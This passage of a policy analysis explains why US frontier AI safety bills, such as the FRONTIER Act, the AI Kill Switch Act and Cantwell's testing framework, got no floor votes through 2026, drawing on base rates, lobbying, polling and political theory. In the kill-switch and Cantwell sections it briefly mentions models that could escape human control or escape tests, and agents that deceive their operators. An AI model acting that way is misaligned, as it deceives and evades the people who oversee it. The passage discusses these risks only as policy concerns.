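| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | June 2023 | Liability | R, D | Senate Commerce | Request for unanimous consent | Cruz's objection | No |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Nov. 2023 | Risk reports, self-certification | R, D | Senate Commerce | Reported | Senate calendar | No |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | April 2024 | Voluntary testing | D, R, I | Senate Commerce | Reported | Senate calendar | No |
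| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Dec. 2024 | Licensing | R, D, I | Senate Commerce | Referred | End of the term | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | May 2025 | Protection for employees | R, D | Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions | Request for unanimous consent | Committee | No |
| AI LEAD Act | Sept. 2025 | Liability | D, R | Senate Judiciary | Referred | Committee | No |
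| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Sept. 2025 | Mandatory testing | R, D | Senate Commerce | Referred | Committee | No |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders | R, D | House Energy and Commerce | Referred | Committee | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | Shutdown orders | D, R | House Homeland Security | Referred | Committee | No |
| AI Emergency Button Act | By Sept. 2026 | Shutdown switch run by the company | R | Bypassed | Request for unanimous consent | Rand Paul's objection | No |
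| Warner's AI safety bill | Sept. 2026 | Mandatory testing | D | Bypassed | Request for unanimous consent | Cruz's objection | Yes |

Nine of the eleven bills had sponsors from both parties. This doesn't show broad support, because a bill can be called bipartisan with one senator from each party, while cloture takes 60 votes.

### Ordinary odds

Most bills fail, whatever their subject. In the 118th Congress, committees reported 8.5% of bills and chambers passed 5.8%. If each of the eleven frontier bills had an independent 5.8% chance of passing its chamber, the probability that none would pass is about 52% (0.942^11). Committees reported two of the eleven, or 18%, which is above the 8.5% average for that Congress.

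AI bills as a group have not done unusually badly either. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the 119th Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms. At a 5.8% rate, about six of the 99 would pass a chamber. The TAKE IT DOWN Act and three small-business bills have done so. The Ratepayer Protection Act, on data centers' power costs, would be a fifth if it counts as an AI bill.

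The 5.8% average includes thousands of bills that nobody with power tried to pass. Schumer sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act while he was majority leader, and Thune became majority leader a few weeks after his bill reached the calendar. Those two bills should have had much better odds than average, so the low average is a poor explanation for why they never got a floor vote.

A shortage of time does not fully explain a missing vote either, since Senate leaders found time for a bill that already had the votes. On 9 November 2026, early in the lame-duck session, the Senate voted 73–25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which covers energy permits and data centers' electricity costs, according to Crowell & Moring.

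### Committee chairs

Cruz objected to two of the eleven bills on the floor, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act had been in his committee since its introduction in September 2025. Blackburn, who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, became a cosponsor in March 2026. *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) suggested she might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but warned that industry opposition could still stop it. There is no sign of a markup in the following eight months, so a subcommittee chair's support was probably not enough without the full committee chair's.

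Cruz did not control the other committees. Grassley's Judiciary Committee did not mark up the AI LEAD Act, and Cassidy's committee did not mark up Grassley's whistleblower bill. In the House, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed in August 2026 for a September markup of the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September, Obernolte still hoped for a November hearing.

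It is also hard to tell whether a chair opposed a bill, since a chair who likes a bill but lacks the votes behaves the same way.

### Two bills that stalled under Democrats

The two bills that the Commerce Committee reported in 2024 are the best test of any explanation that blames one party or one chairman. Neither got a floor vote, even though Cantwell chaired the committee and had written one of them. Schumer also controlled the Senate's schedule, Biden was president, preemption was not in dispute, and large technology companies supported the testing bill.

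Other AI bills failed in the same years. Hickok and Rotenberg list proposals to combat deceptive AI in elections, make political advertising more transparent, require safeguards on high-risk AI and protect personal data, all with support in both parties. Republicans still contributed to these failures, since they ran the House and a few Republican senators fought the testing bill. But Schumer never made them vote on that bill, and he used the last weeks of the session for nominations.

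Timing probably hurt these bills as much as ideology did. In late 2024, Democrats wanted to finish an AI bill before they lost power, and Republicans could expect better terms if they waited. Two years later, the parties' positions were reversed. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reports that House Republicans hoped to pass Obernolte's AI bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January. The bill it describes includes $100 million a year for CAISI, so it may be a wider package than the FRONTIER Act. Trahan, about to join the majority, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act instead.

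In both cases the party about to gain power had a reason to wait, and the waiting mattered because the most serious negotiations came in the last six months of the term. A bill ready in the term's first year would have been less affected.

### State laws, tools and the president

The preemption dispute applies to only two of the eleven bills, both from 2026, and to the unpublished bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating. It could not have hindered earlier bills much, because California and New York had not yet enacted their frontier AI laws. The disagreement is mostly over how strong the federal standards should be. Lieu, for example, said in December 2025 that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard", but he would now reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast.

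Supporters of regulation also disagree about how to regulate. By September 2026, they had three different plans just for switching off a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would give that power to different departments, while Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers to build a switch but let them decide when to use it.

Kennedy asked for unanimous consent on 16 September, arguing that a model able to improve itself might escape human control, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul objected that an open-ended rule could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for analyzing prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay. Paul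 objected to the bill's breadth, which a markup could have narrowed.

Roll Call judged that month that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support, and competing policy tools are one reason. But members of Congress usually settle such differences in committee, so the disagreement lasted partly because no committee held a markup. In April 2026, Obernolte and Lieu combined more than 20 earlier proposals in the American Leadership in AI Act, but that bill had not had a markup by late November either.

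Trump's opposition cannot explain why the four bills lapsed with the 118th Congress, because Biden was president then. Biden's administration had asked lawmakers to develop AI policies, according to WFTV. Since January 2025, congressional leaders have had less reason to spend floor time on a bill that Trump might veto. This influence is hard to measure, because the threat of a veto can stop a bill without a veto. Johnson agreed with Trump and might have blocked the bills anyway. But Thune kept negotiating after Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax, so Trump's opposition did not settle the matter in the Senate.

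### Lobbying

POGO estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, and about $37 million since the start of 2024. *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae, puts the total in the three companies' filings for that quarter at $5.79 million: $2.15 million from Nvidia, $2.11 million from Anthropic and $1.53 million from OpenAI. It attributes the gap to Nvidia using a definition of lobbying from tax law, while the other two used the one in the lobbying statute.

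Older companies spend more on lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology firm. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Digi.no's Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, gives about $6.5 million for Google and $5 million for Microsoft in the first half of 2026, roughly in line with earlier years.

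Frontier AI bills did no better before the recent surge in lobbying spending than during it. Nvidia spent $640,000 on lobbying in 2024 and $6 million in 2025, and neither chamber voted on a frontier bill in either year. The record sums of 2026 therefore cannot explain why no bill got a vote in 2024. Industry lobbying may still have stopped the bills, because Google and Microsoft were already spending heavily and blocking a bill costs less than passing one.

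The companies also did not all want the same thing. POGO notes that some favor more oversight, and Anthropic was showing lawmakers its own bill that October, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability."

Disclosure filings do not settle who is right. OpenAI's filing covers tests of its models' hacking abilities, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors, but a company can lobby for or against safety oversight. *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026), from the Brazilian business magazine Exame, notes that a declared expense does not show that it changed a decision. The filings also leave out campaign donations, so they understate the money involved.

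### Three theories of inaction

In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that the House majority party's most reliable power is *negative agenda control*, the power to keep off the floor any bill that most of its members oppose. Suppose, for illustration, that Republicans control the House and that 210 Democrats and 40 of 220 Republicans support a frontier AI bill. It would pass 250–180, but a Republican Speaker would not call it up because most Republicans oppose it. The missing vote would reflect Republican opposition and would not show whether the House as a whole supported the bill.

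This theory fits the House in 2026, where Johnson opposed regulation and 107 Democrats unsuccessfully asked him for votes on AI. It fits the Senate in 2024 poorly, because most Democrats there probably supported the testing bill, and the obstacles were the 60-vote rule and competition for floor time.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that a group has power when it wins a public decision and also when it can confine public decisions to subjects that do not threaten it. The record on AI looks a little like the second kind of power. Members voted on guidance for small businesses, electricity bills and fake nude images, none of which would change how a frontier developer builds or tests a model. But the same pattern would appear if members only voted on subjects they already agreed on.

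Critics of Bachrach and Baratz complained that an issue nobody raises leaves no evidence. That is less of a problem here because the opposition to these bills was mostly open. Senators held hearings on frontier AI, and Cruz publicly gave his reasons for objecting.

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), David Mayhew assumes that members want to be reelected and argues that they gain from *position-taking*, which means making statements that voters like whether or not anything becomes law. Introducing a bill is an easy way to take a position, and so is requesting unanimous consent when an objection is certain. Nine bills with sponsors in both parties may therefore make Congress seem more eager for a law than it is, though the missing votes may make it seem less eager. Position-taking also affects recorded votes, probably including many of the 99 that senators cast to protect state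 AI laws.

### What judges make of silence

Judges face the same problem when one side in a lawsuit argues that Congress approved of something by leaving it alone. In *Zuber v. Allen* (1969), the Supreme Court called legislative silence "a poor beacon to follow". In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV Corp.* (1990), it said that Congress's failure to enact a proposal it had considered lacks "persuasive significance" because it supports several equally plausible inferences, including that existing law already does what the proposal would do.

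The same inference is possible here. Trump said the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies, and a senator who believed him would see little need for a new law. If the Commerce Department used an older statute to suspend a model in 2027, the developer might argue that the department lacks this power because Congress never passed the FRONTIER Act. Under these precedents that argument should carry little weight, though the developer might still win on the wording of the older statute.

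The Court was interpreting statutes rather than working out what legislators want, but its reasoning applies to both. A bill can go without a vote for many reasons, and the lack of a vote does not show which one was responsible.

### How far a missing vote should move a belief

Simple arithmetic shows how weak the evidence can be. The figures are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose an observer thinks it is 50% likely that a majority of senators support a certain bill, and that majority support raises a bill's chance of a vote from 2% to 10%. Now imagine 1,000 bills like it:

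- Of the 500 with majority support, 50 get a vote and 450 do not.
- Of the 500 without it, 10 get a vote and 490 do not.

That leaves 940 bills without a vote, and 450 of them, or about 48%, have majority support. A missing vote should lower the observer's estimate of the chance that a bill has majority support only from 50% to 48%. A vote would have raised it to 83%, because 50 of the 60 bills that get one have majority support.

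The answer changes if the majority leader backs the bill. Suppose a bill he backs has a 60% chance of a vote if it has majority support and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Then 200 of the 500 bills with majority support and 450 of the 500 without it get no vote. Only 200 of those 650 bills, or about 31%, have majority support.

| Belief in majority support before | After no vote, ordinary bill | After no vote, bill with the leader's backing |
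|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 10% |
| 50% | 48% | 31% |
| 80% | 79% | 64% |

Most of the eleven resemble an ordinary bill, but the Future of AI Innovation Act is closer to one with a leader's backing. Schumer needed 60 votes rather than 51, so his decision not to hold a vote is better evidence of whether 60 senators supported it than of whether a majority did.

The eleven missing votes are not independent evidence, because the bills faced many of the same chairs and leaders in the same crowded months. At an ordinary bill's odds, eleven independent missing votes would lower a 50% belief to about 28%. If the eleven amount to three separate pieces of evidence, the belief falls only to about 44%. The calculation also assumes a single question, but a senator could easily support testing and oppose liability.

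A missing vote could even be evidence that a bill had majority support. Leaders who dislike a bill have the most reason to block it when they expect it to pass. They also sometimes call a vote they expect to lose, as Senate Republicans did in September 2026 with the Ratepayer Protection Act, which fell three votes short of cloture. If such leaders allowed votes on 3% of the bills with majority support and 5% of the rest, a missing vote would raise the observer's belief that a bill had majority support from 50% to 50.5%.

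Sponsor lists, committee votes and public statements are better evidence of support or opposition than a missing floor vote, because they come from particular members. On most frontier AI bills, though, they cover only a few people.

### What voters want

Voters' views are easier to find out. In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, while 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation was 74% among Democrats and 61% among Republicans. Navigator is a progressive polling group, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* also found 61% of Republicans in favor of stricter rules, along with 80% of Democrats. That poll covered 4,506 adults, including 3,526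 registered voters, with a margin of error of two points, according to *對AI疑慮升高？* from the Taiwanese news site UDN.

An AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast (Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026)). In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 54% of voters thought Congress was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and 62% said AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future. The 62% figure was about the same in August 2025, before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack does not seem to have worried many more people.

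These majorities do not show how a senator should vote on a particular bill. "More regulation" could mean testing for nerve agents, limits on data centers or protection for jobs, and 84% of voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll saw AI as a threat to American workers. Navigator found that people trusted independent experts outside government and industry most to regulate AI, which is closer to the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers than to the Energy Department program that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed.

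Navigator found that respondents still ranked AI behind inflation and the economy as a priority. A leader who keeps a popular bill off the floor risks little if few voters choose a candidate because of it. But Republican leaders could not claim that their own voters opposed regulation, so the missing votes are a poor measure of public opinion.

### The test that starts in January 2027

The next Congress will change some of the suspected causes and leave others in place. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, by Lau and colleagues' count. Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee, probably to Cantwell. The 60-vote rule and Trump's veto will remain.

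Cantwell published six principles for AI legislation on 7 October 2026. Under them, NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, including safeguards against loss of control and against agents escaping from tests, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers complied. Developers would have to disclose risks and report serious incidents. An aide suggested that officials with national security expertise could test whether models help with weapons, while outside groups could test whether agents deceive their operators.

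This proposal goes well beyond the bill that Cantwell and Young reintroduced in February, under which the standards would be voluntary. But the proposal is not yet a bill, and her staff said it might become more than one. They had not decided how to enforce it, although they mentioned civil and criminal penalties.

Democrats will have more sponsors for AI bills than they need. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and Lieu is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Ro Khanna of California reportedly plans to propose a ban on models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, is joining the House and is unlikely to want Congress to override those laws. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus to help write bills. National Law Review reports that Democrats disagree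 over licensing, liability, taxes and a proposal for the government to charter AI firms as it does banks.

Getting enough votes is harder. If all 56 Senate Democrats support a bill, they need four Republicans for cloture. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so with every member voting they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans. What happens next will help distinguish, at least roughly, between the explanations for a missing vote.

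| If the main obstacle was | Then in 2027 and 2028 |
|---|---|
| Republican committee chairs | Committees report frontier bills early, and both chambers vote on one |
| The filibuster | A Senate bill wins a majority on cloture but falls short of 60 |
| Trump's opposition | Both chambers pass a bill, and he vetoes it |
| State laws | Republicans refuse a bill that leaves stricter state laws in force |
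| Disagreement over tools | Committees report several rival bills, and leaders call up none |

Two of these could easily look alike, because a Republican senator who does not want to oppose Trump might cite the patchwork of state laws instead. A large AI accident would also make the comparison harder, since it could lead Congress to pass a bill that none of these changes would have been enough to pass.

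The whistleblower bill is a clearer test. Sanders, who said in November that Congress was "way, way, way behind where it should be", expects to chair the committee that never marked up the bill. If Grassley reintroduces it and it stalls again, hostile Republican chairs will be a less convincing explanation.

Democrats can also act without a floor vote. House committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, and from January they will be able to issue subpoenas. National Law Review expects this kind of oversight to come first, and says children's online safety and chip export controls have the best chance of becoming law.

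Schumer will have fewer excuses than in 2024, because he will have no reason to rush Trump's nominees through. If he wants to know how many Republicans would oppose a frontier bill, he can file for cloture and make them vote.
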